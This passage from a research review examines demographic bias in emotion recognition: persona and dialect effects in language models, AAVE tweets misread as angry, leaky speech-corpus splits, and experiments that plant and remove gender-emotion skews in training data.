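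Herbert and colleagues tried several remedies for gender bias on Mistral, which originally showed a gender difference for only one of the 26 emotions. Telling it to "disregard any gender bias you have" left one borderline difference, as did asking it to reason step by step. Adding two example captions with swapped genders and identical labels led to significant differences for five emotions. Fine-tuning on male and female versions of 100 captions left none, but since the original model had only one, this result could easily be luck.

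Race has a much larger effect when models take on a persona. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. The prompts assigned each model one of 12 personas, which differed in race (White, Black or Asian), gender and age (25 or 60). The model rated its reactions to 600 news headlines on six scales with three options each, such as calm, neutral or angry. The researchers ran every prompt six times with the options in different orders and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed.

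They compared Black with White personas for each combination of model, scale and type of headline. The difference was significant in 84 comparisons, and in 82 of these the Black persona had the more negative reaction. Headlines about race, immigration or policing do not explain this, because the median odds ratio was 0.59 on the other headlines and 0.61 on those about race. An odds ratio of 0.59 means that if White personas received a positive rating half the time, Black personas would receive one 37 per cent of the time.

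The largest gaps were often for anger. After the researchers labelled the false headlines as false, the odds ratio for anger was 0.094 for Nemotron and 0.144 for GPT-5.4 mini. With the same labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave nearly every persona the same rating on four of the scales and rated the Black personas slightly more positively on the other two.

The models did not reproduce the 2024 gender pattern. On false headlines without a label, GPT-5.4 mini rated female personas as angrier, more fearful and less happy than male ones. One reason may be that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked for a single emotion, so a model that chose sadness for a woman could not also choose anger. Separate scales let a model rate her as both sad and angry.

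Nationality also changes the answers. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) repeated the ISEAR question with four models and 110 nationalities, alone and in combination with gender. For a big fight with one's parents, for example, a model answered anger as an American and sadness as a Zambian. The differences were statistically significant, and the study interprets them as overgeneralised cultural norms.

AlDahoul and colleagues stress that their ratings are simulated reactions and do not measure how real Black or White readers feel. The ratings also do not show that the same models would misread a message from a Black user. The models they chose are small and inexpensive, so larger ones may behave differently. Together with the caption test, these results suggest that newer models still strongly associate race with negative emotion, but that a passing mention of gender in a description changes their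 readings only slightly, if at all.

### From names to ways of writing

A model that passes every swap test may still do worse on one group because it has trouble with how that group writes. Smirnov and colleagues, who compared classifiers with the moods that users chose for their own posts, also tested nine open language models. They asked each model only whether a post was positive, negative or neutral and did not mention the writer's gender, so there was no name or pronoun to swap. All nine made more errors on men's posts. The gap depended on the mood. Across all the classifiers, missed emotions would make a group of women seem on average 24 per cent more "excited" than an equally excited group of men, but only 4 per cent more "annoyed".

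Dialect is a similar cue. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own grammar, as in "She a nurse" or "They be the real troublemakers", and models see less of it in training than mainstream English. In toxicity detection, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers flagged harmless AAVE tweets as offensive more often than other harmless tweets.

The main audit of emotion models is *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025). It started with 5.8 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. Removing very short tweets and those with links left 2.7 million.

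Dorn and colleagues estimated how much AAVE each tweet contains with a dialect density score, which averages the values of 15 features. These include the missing verb in "She a nurse", the habitual "be", the "done" in "she done left already", "ain't", local slang, the n-word, and "ass" as a suffix or pronoun, as in "some random-ass bar". A program gives each feature a value between 0 and 1 using text searches, grammatical analysis or a language model. A single feature at full strength gives a score of 1/15, or 0.067, just below the 0.07 at which they call a tweet AAVE-dense.

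The score is higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation 0.68), so it partly reflects who is writing. But not all African Americans write in AAVE, and other people use some of its features.

For the test set, Dorn and colleagues drew 875 tweets, about half of them dense in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and asked 12 people to rate the strength of seven emotions in them. Three raters were African American speakers of AAVE, whom the paper calls the in-group, and nine did not speak it. Only the in-group's ratings determined the labels of the AAVE-dense tweets, while all 12 people's ratings counted for the rest, which the paper treats as General American English. The paper calls these labels "silver" because such a small group cannot represent a whole community.

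### More anger, less joy

The researchers tested seven models. The four that performed best were SpanEmo, which is popular in social science; a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions; GPT-4o mini; and Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on oral histories, folk tales and community publications.

Among tweets labelled as not containing anger, SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of those in General American English and 60 per cent of the AAVE-dense ones. The false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on AAVE as on General American English for GPT-4o mini, 2.6 times for Latimer and 2.3 times for the RoBERTa model. GPT-4o mini made far fewer such errors overall than SpanEmo. Its overall rate of 12 per cent implies about 7 per cent on General American English and 20 per cent on AAVE.

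Disgust followed a similar pattern in all of these models except SpanEmo. Joy showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o mini missed joy four times as often in AAVE-dense tweets as in the others, Latimer 3.5 times and SpanEmo 1.8 times. These differences almost disappear in the averages, so an audit that reported only averages would miss them. GPT-4o mini's average precision was 0.57 on AAVE-dense tweets and 0.55 on the whole set, and its average recall was 0.69 and 0.70.

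SpanEmo gives each emotion a score between 0 and 1, and Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present at 0.05 or above, far below the 0.5 that developers commonly use. This low threshold partly explains why SpanEmo found anger in so many tweets of both kinds. It cannot explain the whole disparity, because GPT-4o mini names emotions directly and has a larger ratio.

The fourfold ratio for joy comes from a small number of errors, since GPT-4o mini missed joy only 9 per cent of the time overall. If each half of the test set had 100 joyful tweets, the model might have missed 4 in one half and 16 in the other, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 11.6. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure.

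Fine-tuning on more diverse text helped little. Latimer's disparities were somewhat smaller than GPT-4o mini's. The largest improvement was for disgust, where the disparity was 2.3 instead of 2.9. Giving the language models examples, or examples with explanations that AAVE speakers had written, hardly changed their overall accuracy.

### One or two raters per tweet

Dorn and colleagues used different numbers of raters per tweet for the two halves they compared. Of the AAVE-dense tweets, 76 per cent had two raters and 24 per cent had one. The other tweets had 3.4 raters on average. Four of the 12 raters also co-wrote the paper.

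The number of raters alone can create a gap in false positives. In one part of the paper, an emotion counts as present if one rater marks it as strong or two mark it as slight. Suppose each rater has a 50 per cent chance of marking strong anger in a borderline tweet and otherwise marks none. The tweet then has no anger label 50 per cent of the time with one rater, 25 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three. A model that calls all borderline tweets angry would have about 2.5 times as many false positives on them in the AAVE half as in the other half, without any bias towards the dialect.

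Elsewhere, the paper defines the label as the most frequent rating, or "slight" if the raters split between the extremes. Under that rule, the borderline tweet gets no anger label half the time with three raters and 31 per cent of the time with the mix of one and two raters, and the distortion favours the AAVE half. It is therefore unclear whether the labels exaggerate or understate the disparity. Dorn and colleagues could check by randomly dropping raters from the second half until every tweet had one or two.

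In-group raters marked every emotion, including anger, more often than the other raters did in both halves of the data, except for disgust in AAVE-dense tweets, which the other raters marked more often. The disagreement must therefore be about which tweets are angry, and the models' false positives for anger can't be explained by copying other raters who see more anger overall.

Dorn and colleagues also compared each model with each group of raters. All four of the better models tended to agree more with the outsiders on anger, joy and disgust, and more with the in-group on love. Careless in-group rating is unlikely to explain the result for anger, since the in-group raters agreed with one another more than the outsiders did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.50). But the in-group had only three raters, and a different three could change the finding. The people who wrote the tweets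 did not help label them.

### Swear words

Profanity is one explanation for the false anger. Dorn and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict each rater's and each model's labels from the dialect features in a tweet, and averaged the absolute values of the significant coefficients.

| Feature | In-group raters | Other raters | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
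| "Ass" as a suffix or pronoun | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

They conclude that profanity influences the models and the outsiders more than it influences the in-group. An outsider who reads "random-ass" as hostile, when it only intensifies "random", will label the tweet angry or disgusted. The figures support this conclusion more strongly for the outsiders than for the models, whose coefficient for the n-word is closer to the in-group's. The averages also omit non-significant coefficients, which makes every group's dependence look larger than it is.

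Together, the dialect features explained 27 per cent of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, 26 per cent in the outsiders', 20 per cent in the in-group's and 17 per cent in GPT-4o mini's. Profanity is therefore a better explanation for SpanEmo's errors than for GPT-4o mini's, even though GPT-4o mini had the larger disparity.

Two of the dialect score's 15 features are profanities, so a tweet that contains both scores 0.13 and counts as AAVE-dense even if its grammar is entirely mainstream. The AAVE half is therefore likely to contain more swearing. A model that reads too much anger into swear words would make more errors there, whatever dialect the writer used. The cause makes little difference to people who are misread, but it matters for the remedy. Training data with more AAVE grammar will not help much if the problem is swear words whose meaning differs between friends and strangers.

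A controlled test would compare each tweet's score with the score of a General American English version that has the same meaning and the same amount of profanity. Like swapping "sister" for "brother" to test for gender effects, this would need no emotion labels. It is harder to carry out than the gender swap because a change of dialect can also alter the tone for a human reader.

### Neighbourhoods

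Dorn and colleagues ran the models on the full collection of 2.7 million tweets to see how the errors could affect research on communities. They calculated how often each emotion appeared in each neighbourhood and correlated this with the census figures for race. They left out GPT-4o mini and Latimer, which they had run on only 2,500 tweets because of the cost.

| Predicted emotion | Correlation with share of African American residents | Correlation with share of White residents |
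|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.27 | −0.51 |
| Joy | −0.10 | 0.27 |

These figures are medians over the models. A correlation of 0.27 means the share of African American residents accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods. For joy, it accounts for 1 per cent. The paper reports both correlations as significant at the 1 per cent level. But its map divides the county into 272 neighbourhoods, and with that number a correlation must exceed about 0.12 to be significant even at the 5 per cent level. The correlation for joy is weaker than that, so its link with the share of African American residents is doubtful.

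The correlation with White residents is stronger in both cases, which suggests that the models respond to more than AAVE. Los Angeles has large Latino and Asian populations, and its neighbourhoods also differ in income and age, which the analysis does not account for. A tweet's location is where somebody posted it, which may not be where they live.

Nobody labelled the emotions in the 2.7 million tweets, so the correlations could reflect a model's errors, real differences in what people wrote, or both. Residents of a neighbourhood with heavier policing or worse housing might have more to be angry about. Errors probably contribute something, because false positive rates in the labelled sample were higher for AAVE-dense tweets. If SpanEmo's error rates in that sample held everywhere, it would label 60 per cent of tweets as angry in a neighbourhood that wrote only AAVE-dense tweets and 25 per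 cent in one that wrote no such tweets, even if nobody in either had written an angry tweet. But the labelled sample cannot show how much of the measured correlation comes from such errors.

The tweets' age adds to the uncertainty. The slang list reflects usage from 2010 to 2014, and expressions that marked AAVE then may since have spread to other young people or disappeared. Models released since then may also have learned them. Newer versions have replaced the audit's language models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and a small DeepSeek model), so its exact ratios should not be applied to models of late 2026.

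### Sentiment tools and generated AAVE

Simpler sentiment tools, which label text as positive or negative without naming an emotion, show related problems. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested three sentiment tools (VADER, TextBlob and Flair) and two families of toxicity detectors on text from YouTube, Twitter and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the tools were biased with respect to African American English expressions in most settings. The interviews are useful because unusual spelling and hashtags cannot explain a bias that also appears in transcribed speech.

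Language models can write AAVE, which makes test sentences easy to produce. But *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sentiment analysis rated AAVE text from the models as more positive than AAVE text from people. The models' text still contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in a very cheerful tone. A test set made this way would contain too few of the blunt, profane or joking messages that emotion models misread, so a model could pass it and still wrongly label people's real messages as angry.

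## How test splits and new corpora expose inflated accuracy

Recorded voices are harder to edit than text, so speech researchers more often test models by changing how they split recordings into training and test data. If accuracy falls when test clips no longer share something with the training clips, the model was probably relying on what they shared.

| Split | What it keeps apart | What a model can still exploit |
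|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual clips | Each speaker's manner, wording, recording conditions, links between group and emotion |
| Speaker-disjoint | Speakers | Wording, recording conditions, links between group and emotion |
| Speaker- and sentence-disjoint | Speakers and sentences | Recording conditions, links between group and emotion |
| Cross-corpus | Speakers, and usually sentences and recording conditions | Links that hold in both corpora |

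A speaker-disjoint split doesn't remove a link between gender and emotion, because the women in the test data usually have the same mix of emotions as the women in the training data. In the worked example, the model that uses gender would still score 88.8 per cent on speakers who weren't in its training data.

### Speakers who appear on both sides

Some corpora come with a random split as their official benchmark. The test set of *LSSED* (2021), a corpus with 820 speakers, is a random 20 per cent of the clips, so most test speakers probably also appear in the training data.

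Random splits are most damaging when individual speakers express only one emotion. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) describes a corpus of emergency calls in which raters heard only neutral speech from 322 of the 807 speakers. With a random split, a model could recognise one of these voices and predict "neutral" without using any cues to emotion. The researchers left these speakers out of their experiments.

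In most acted corpora every actor performs every emotion, so the speaker's identity doesn't predict the label. A random split still raises accuracy, because the model can learn how a particular actor sounds when angry and is then tested on the same actor. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond accuracy*, an audit of seven models from five papers. They trained each model twice on each of three corpora, RAVDESS, EMO-DB (ten German actors) and SAVEE (four British men), once with a random split and once with a speaker-disjoint one. The table shows four of the models.

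| Accuracy (per cent), random → speaker-disjoint | Altered copies of clips | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |

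Accuracy fell in all 21 combinations of model and corpus, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time on RAVDESS and 14.3 per cent on the other two corpora.

Near-duplicate clips, as well as shared speakers, contribute to these drops. Four of the seven models came from papers that enlarge the corpus with altered copies of each clip, for instance by shifting the pitch or changing the speed. In the random condition, as in those papers, the copies were made before splitting. Suppose each clip has three copies and 20 per cent of the enlarged corpus goes to the test set. The chance that all three other versions of a test clip also land in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, so nearly every test clip has a near-duplicate in the training data. Accuracy fell by 46 points on average for the four models with copies and by 18 for the three without. The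 two sets of models also differ in design, so the 28-point difference is only a rough guide to the effect of the copies.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu go too far in concluding that most of the published accuracy on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers instead of emotions. A model that could only identify actors, even perfectly, would do no better than chance at classifying emotion. The speaker-disjoint models also had fewer voices to learn from. On SAVEE, setting aside one man for testing and another for validation leaves two for training. But the shortage of voices can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because EmoFormer still fell from 80.4 to 49.6 per cent on EARS, which has 107 speakers.

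The drops in accuracy are not evidence of a demographic shortcut either, because they are largest on SAVEE, where all the speakers are men and gender cannot help a model predict emotion.

The wav2vec 2.0 model lost the least accuracy. The audit suggests that pretraining may have removed speakers' individual traits from its representations, but Chiu and colleagues identified speakers almost perfectly from the embeddings of one pretrained model, which gives reason to doubt this. A simpler explanation is that pretraining on 960 hours of speech had already exposed the model to a wide range of voices.

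### Wording that gives away the emotion

Meyer, Buschermöhle and Fingscheidt (2018), in *What Do Classifiers Actually Learn?*, made a minor change to the split of a popular speech emotion recognition corpus, and accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points. They concluded that the classifier had learned the linguistic content instead of the emotion. This can happen when each emotion has its own sentences and the same sentences occur in the training and test data, because a model then only has to recognise the sentence. Using different speakers for training and testing doesn't help, because they say the same sentences.

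One corpus with this design is eNTERFACE, whose speakers reacted to each emotional situation with sentences written for that emotion. In CREMA-D, the actors spoke the same 12 sentences in every emotion. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2-Audio on both corpora without training it on either. When they asked it to transcribe a clip before naming the emotion, its macro-F1 rose from 40 to 60 on eNTERFACE but fell from 66 to 20 on CREMA-D. This suggests that a model can infer the label from the words in eNTERFACE. A second model, Audio Flamingo 3, did not benefit from transcribing, so this evidence comes from one model.

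*Beyond the Labels* (2024), by Pešán and colleagues, reports a smaller drop on CLSE, a corpus of people speaking under different amounts of mental load. Some sentences occurred in both the training and test data, and removing the overlap lowered a HuBERT model's test score from 0.74 to 0.52. CLSE has no emotion labels, but the same kind of overlap can inflate scores on emotion corpora.

Pešán and colleagues kept the IEMOCAP split unchanged and showed that a clip's scenario, without any sound, predicts its emotion with a score of 0.62, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 for speech models. Models could therefore use the scenario as a shortcut, but this comparison doesn't show that the speech models do, because a model could reach 0.7 from the voice alone.

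*Focal Loss based Residual Convolutional Neural Network for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019) used only IEMOCAP's improvised conversations because the scripted ones correlated too strongly with the labels. *Analyzing the Influence of Dataset Composition for Emotion Recognition* (Sutherland, Magg and colleagues, 2021) found that the make-up of the full corpus causes models that use its transcripts to generalise less well.

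IEMOCAP also has no agreed test procedure. Some researchers hold out one speaker at a time, which leaves the other speaker's half of the same conversations in the training data. Others hold out a whole session, but the actors in other sessions performed the same scripts. A split by both speaker and script removes this overlap, and models that combine sound with transcripts score lower on it than on a split by speaker alone.

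With a small corpus, researchers have to choose whether speakers or words overlap between the training and test data. TESS has only two speakers, so *AudioFM* (2026) holds out words, and both voices appear in training and test. It holds out 18 of the 91 actors in CREMA-D and four of the 24 in RAVDESS. Four actors are too few to measure a gender gap.

### Leaks that a speaker-disjoint split misses

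Test data can influence a model even when no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. Many studies normalise each speaker's measurements by subtracting that speaker's average and dividing by the spread. If an actor performs every emotion equally often, the average falls near the middle of the actor's range, and the angry clips stand out above it. A call centre that hears a new customer for ten seconds has no such average. If the customer is angry throughout, subtracting the average of those ten seconds would remove the signs of anger.

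One of the five audited papers used speaker-disjoint splits on RAVDESS and reported 84.3 per cent accuracy with speaker normalisation and 75.7 per cent without it. In *Acoustic Features and Neural Representations for Categorical Emotion Recognition from Speech*, Keesing, Koh and Witbrock compared 17 sets of features on 17 corpora. They held out speakers throughout but warned that their normalisation by speaker might still overestimate performance. Scores were lower in preliminary tests that normalised with training data only.

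Speech language models add another source of leakage, because their training data may include the test corpus. Zhang and colleagues point out that Audio Flamingo 3's published training data include IEMOCAP and MELD. Qwen2-Audio had a higher macro-F1 than Audio Flamingo 3 on 26 of the 35 corpora in their study, but a lower one on both IEMOCAP and MELD. If the nine or so corpora where Audio Flamingo 3 did better were a random selection, they would include both IEMOCAP and MELD about 6 per cent of the time.

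Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed its training data. Without further training, the model labelled 65 per cent of the CREMA-D test clips correctly. The correct answers seem to have been the emotions the actors were asked to portray. If so, the model did far better than the corpus's own listeners, who identified about 41 per cent of those emotions by voice alone. The model may be good at recognising acted emotion, but earlier exposure to the corpus would also explain the result.

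### From one corpus to another

Testing on a different corpus removes most of these leaks, and scores usually fall sharply. *SETEAB* (2026) trained models on one corpus and tested them on another, using 12 pairings of IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE. The best model averaged 37.5 per cent accuracy.

*SpEmoC* (2026) reports in-domain and cross-corpus macro-F1 scores for one model trained separately on three collections of emotional clips.

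| Trained on | Tested on SpEmoC | Tested on MELD | Tested on CAER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpEmoC | 52.7 | 26.6 | 17.1 |
| MELD | 21.0 | 38.6 | 17.6 |
| CAER | 8.9 | 21.2 | 12.7 |

The model trained on SpEmoC lost 26 points when tested on MELD. But even the model trained on MELD scored only 38.6 there, so about 14 of the 26 points may reflect a harder test. The other 12 come from training on a different corpus. On CAER, the model trained on CAER did worst of the three. Comparing one model's scores on two test sets mixes the model's weaknesses with differences in test difficulty, so it is safer to compare different models on the same clips.

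Researchers often attribute drops in accuracy across corpora to shortcuts. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on a mixture of human and synthetic speech had average in-domain accuracy of 73 per cent on human clips and 89 per cent on synthetic ones. The classifiers did poorly on speech from generators absent from the training data, and the paper concludes that they exploit in-domain shortcuts. That is likely, since a generator may mark "sad" in its own consistent way. But the new generators may also have expressed the requested emotions less clearly, in which case human listeners might do badly too.

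*Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025) compared pretrained models on five corpora in English, Spanish, German and Greek. Models pretrained on many languages transferred poorly between corpora. TRILLsson, which was pretrained to capture how people speak rather than what they say, performed best.

Testing on a new corpus usually changes several things at once. The four corpora in Zhang and colleagues' cross-corpus design, CREMA-D, IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, share a language, but the number of emotions ranges from four to eight and the recordings range from acted sentences to podcasts. CREMA-D is labeled with the emotion the speaker was asked to express, while the others are labeled with the emotion people perceived. A model trained on CREMA-D could lose accuracy on MSP-Podcast for any of these reasons, even if it did not use the speaker's gender, age or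 race.

### Gaps between groups on new data

Few studies break down cross-corpus results by group. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* scored one model on a podcast test set and an in-house collection, using a variant of average recall. The training data contained more men's speech than women's.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast test set | 45.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
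| In-house test set | 28.6 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

The score fell by 17 points for women and 6 for men. The paper suggests that the skewed training data contributed. This is consistent with a model trained on too few women to generalise to new ones, which need not involve a demographic shortcut. The emotions of the particular women in the in-house recordings might also be harder to recognise.

*Is It Still Fair?* adapted models from English to Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts and tested them in both languages. It also combined phonetic anchoring, the best of its three adaptation methods, with two remedies for gender bias that used only the English data. The table shows its results averaged over four emotions. The gap is the absolute difference in recall between women and men.

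| Method | Recall, English | Recall, Mandarin | Gender gap, English | Gender gap, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | 69.3 | 58.2 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial training | 63.5 | 54.8 | 3.2 | 16.6 |
| Phonetic anchoring | 67.5 | 61.3 | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| Phonetic anchoring with Fairway | 71.3 | 60.7 | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| Phonetic anchoring with reweighting | 68.6 | 60.3 | 2.5 | 9.4 |

The gap in recall between women and men was larger on the Mandarin corpus with every method, so a model with similar recall for both genders on its own corpus may lose that balance on another. The gender with higher recall on the Mandarin corpus varied with the method for every emotion except neutral speech, and even for neutral speech the two sets of results for the reweighted model disagree. A demographic shortcut carried over from English should favour the same gender each time, so these results look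 more like models that are unreliable in a new language.

*Is It Still Fair?* concludes that remedies applied to the English data do not carry over to Mandarin, but its figures for the average parity gap are more favourable. Reweighting, which gives training clips different weights so that gender and emotion become unrelated, reduced this gap by almost the same amount in both languages, from 0.37 to 0.17 on English and from 0.55 to 0.36 on Mandarin. The gap in error rates shrank less on Mandarin, from 0.52 to 0.44, and the gap in recall did not shrink.

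There is even less evidence on age. *EM2LDL* (2025) trained models on younger speakers and tested them on older ones, then did the reverse, within a single multilingual corpus. This keeps the corpus builders and labelling procedure constant, which a cross-corpus test cannot do. Error was measured as the distance between the predicted mix of emotions and the raters' mix, where 0 is a perfect match. For one version of Whisper, the distance was 1.16 when it was trained on older speakers and tested on younger ones, and 0.96 in the reverse direction. Training on older speakers may transfer less well to younger ones, or younger speakers may be harder to predict whichever group the model is trained on. Testing each group with a model trained on that same group would help to separate these explanations.

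### Isolating the demographic share

To measure a demographic shortcut, researchers would need to change only the link between group and emotion. They could hold out some speakers from a naturally skewed corpus, train a model on the rest, and test it twice on the held-out speakers, first on the original clips and then after rebalancing women and men within each emotion. Both tests would use the same speakers, sentences, microphones and raters.

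In the CREMA-D test set counted by Lin, Chou and Lee, men spoke fewer clips than women in every emotion. One way to balance the set by gender is to keep all 368 of the men's clips and select 368 of the women's with the same mix of emotions. But this raises the share of neutral clips from 57 to 68 per cent, which alone would raise the accuracy of a model that favours "neutral".

Weighting the clips avoids the problem. Each clip's weight is the number of clips expected for that gender and emotion if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The men's 250 neutral clips would each count as 210/250, or 0.84, and the women's 263 as 1.15. This removes the link between gender and emotion without changing the totals for either. The score becomes noisier, though, because the men's seven sad clips would each count 2.46 times.

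A model could score lower on the weighted test without using gender. The men's sad clips may be harder to recognise because the actors performed them less clearly, and the weighting makes those clips count for more. Researchers would therefore need a comparison model trained on data weighted the same way as the test. If the ordinary model lost six points between the two tests and the comparison model lost two, the four-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of what the ordinary model gained from the skew. Stereotypes in the raters' labels would still affect both tests.

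No published study seems to have run this test on a naturally skewed emotion corpus. *Is It Still Fair?* balances women and men overall but not within each emotion. *EMO-Debias* (2025) deliberately changes the gender ratios in the training data but leaves the test set unchanged. The first half of the test needs no new training and could be run by reweighting the existing predictions from earlier audits.

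## Training experiments that plant and remove the correlation

Researchers can test whether a skewed corpus causes a gap between groups by skewing one on purpose. Three studies from National Taiwan University do this: *EMO-Debias*, *CO-VADA* by Tsai and colleagues, and the study by Lin, Chou and Lee that supplied the CREMA-D counts above. In each, the researchers cut the training data until one gender had about 20 times as many clips as the other within every emotion, then tested the model on the original test set. They skewed the development data in the same way, so routine checks on those clips during training would not expose the shortcut.

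The table shows one of the five CREMA-D training sets.

| Training clips | Angry | Disgust | Fear | Happy | Neutral | Sad | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 | 86 | 6 | 5 | 1,080 | 2 | 1,419 |
| Women | 12 | 4 | 127 | 102 | 54 | 58 | 357 |

The researchers trained a small classifier on these data on top of WavLM, whose weights they kept fixed. Without any measure to counter the skew, the model had a macro-F1 of 0.651, a true positive rate gap of 0.278 and a demographic parity gap of 0.103. A model that correctly identified 70 per cent of one gender's clips for each emotion and 42 per cent of the other's would have about the same true positive rate gap. Random guessing had a gap of 0.060, so even a perfectly fair model would probably not reach 0.

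*EMO-Debias* also varied the strength of the skew.

| Gender ratio within each emotion | CREMA-D: F1 | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | MSP-Podcast: F1 | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1:5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1:10 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
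| 1:20 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1:40 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

This is the most direct evidence that a link between gender and emotion in the training data causes unequal errors. The gaps grow at every step, while the test clips, their labels and the type of model stay the same. F1 barely changes, so a developer who tracked only F1 would miss the growing gaps.

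The skewed training set above has only five happy clips from men, but a further experiment by Lin, Chou and Lee makes it unlikely that this shortage, rather than a shortcut, explains the gap. They downsampled the set, discarding clips from the larger gender until each emotion had equal numbers of women and men. This left 166 of the 1,776 clips, including all five happy clips from men. The true positive rate gap fell to 0.094, so most of it came from the surplus of happy women. Part of the fall may reflect lower accuracy, since F1 dropped to 0.598.

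### How far the planted skew is from real corpora

Cramér's V for gender and emotion is 0.85 in the training set above, compared with 0.20 in the test set, which the researchers did not alter. The gender ratio in that test set reaches 5 to 1 for sadness but stays below 3 to 1 for every other emotion. The MSP-Podcast test clips are more balanced, and the most uneven emotion is contempt, at 2 to 1.

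*EMO-Debias* justifies its ratios by citing the ratio of men to women in two speech collections, which is more than 9 to 1 in an early version of Common Voice and 2.4 to 1 in TIMIT. But those figures count speakers or recordings overall, not by emotion.

In the *EMO-Debias* results, the true positive rate gap rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the skew ratio. Nobody trained a model at a 2 to 1 skew, but if the pattern holds there, that skew would add about 0.02 to the gap on MSP-Podcast and 0.03 to 0.04 on CREMA-D. Effects that small would be hard to tell from chance differences between speakers.

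All three studies planted a link with gender only. The effect of a link with age or race is untested, and it might be weaker if models detect those traits less easily.

Herbert and colleagues tried a more extreme skew in text. They fine-tuned language models on captions about only men or only women, then tested them on captions with the gender removed. They suggest that each model may lean towards the emotions typical of the gender it saw. Such a model could pass a test that swaps "man" for "woman", because it would give the same skewed answer to both versions.

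### Training against an adversary

Gorrostieta and colleagues made an early attempt to remove gender from a speech emotion recognition (SER) model in 2019. Their model predicted how energetic each clip sounded. Their version of MSP-Podcast underrepresented women, but they did not plant a correlation between gender and emotion in it.

They trained a second, very simple network, the adversary, to guess the speaker's gender from the emotion model's score and the true label (high or low energy). Because the adversary already has the true label, it can do better only if the score reveals something about gender beyond what the label reveals. A score that reveals nothing more satisfies equal error rates. The emotion model learns to predict energy while making the adversary fail, by moving its weights against the direction

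∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

Here ∇L_P is the gradient of the emotion model's error, and ∇L_A is the gradient of the adversary's error. The middle term removes the part of the emotion model's update that would help the adversary, and the last term pushes the update toward increasing the adversary's error, with strength α.

Their alternative adds a penalty to the emotion model's error instead of using an adversary. The penalty is the difference between the model's recall for women and for men on low-energy clips, plus the same difference on high-energy clips. Pang and colleagues later applied a penalty based on the same idea to speech language models.

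| Training | Agreement with raters | Agreement, women minus men | True positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.684 | −0.234 | −0.067 |
| With adversary | 0.518 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| With recall penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 | −0.016 |

The adversary nearly closed or even reversed the gap in agreement, but greatly reduced accuracy. It also made training unstable, and results varied widely across ten runs that differed only in their random starting point. The penalty kept training stable and reduced accuracy only a little, but left most of the gap.

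The last column is a poor test for a shortcut because it adds the signed differences for low-energy and high-energy clips. In the worked example, the model that uses gender has 33 points higher recall for women on happy clips and 33 points lower recall on angry ones, so the differences would cancel and give a gap of 0.

*EMO-Debias* tried adversarial training on the planted skew. On CREMA-D, the parity gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.04, but the true positive rate gap grew from 0.28 to 0.64. The paper's explanation is that clips often carry several emotions at once, and erasing gender disrupts the relations between them.

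A calculation error seems at least as likely. An emotion's overall F1 is a weighted average of the women's F1 and the men's. With XLSR, the study's other pretrained model, the adversarial version had an overall F1 of 0.67 and a gap of 0.68 between genders. If the genders had equal weight and the gap were similar for every emotion, one gender would have an F1 of 1.01, above the maximum of 1. *EMO-Debias* therefore gives little reason to believe that adversarial training is as harmful as it reports.

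### Thirteen remedies on two corpora

*EMO-Debias* compares 13 methods at the 1:20 skew. Eight of them need to know each training speaker's gender. Besides downsampling and adversarial training with one or three adversaries, these are:

- Reweighting, which counts rare combinations more heavily. With the formula that Lin, Chou and Lee use, a happy clip from a man in the table above counts 107/5, or 21.4 times, and one from a woman 1.05 times.
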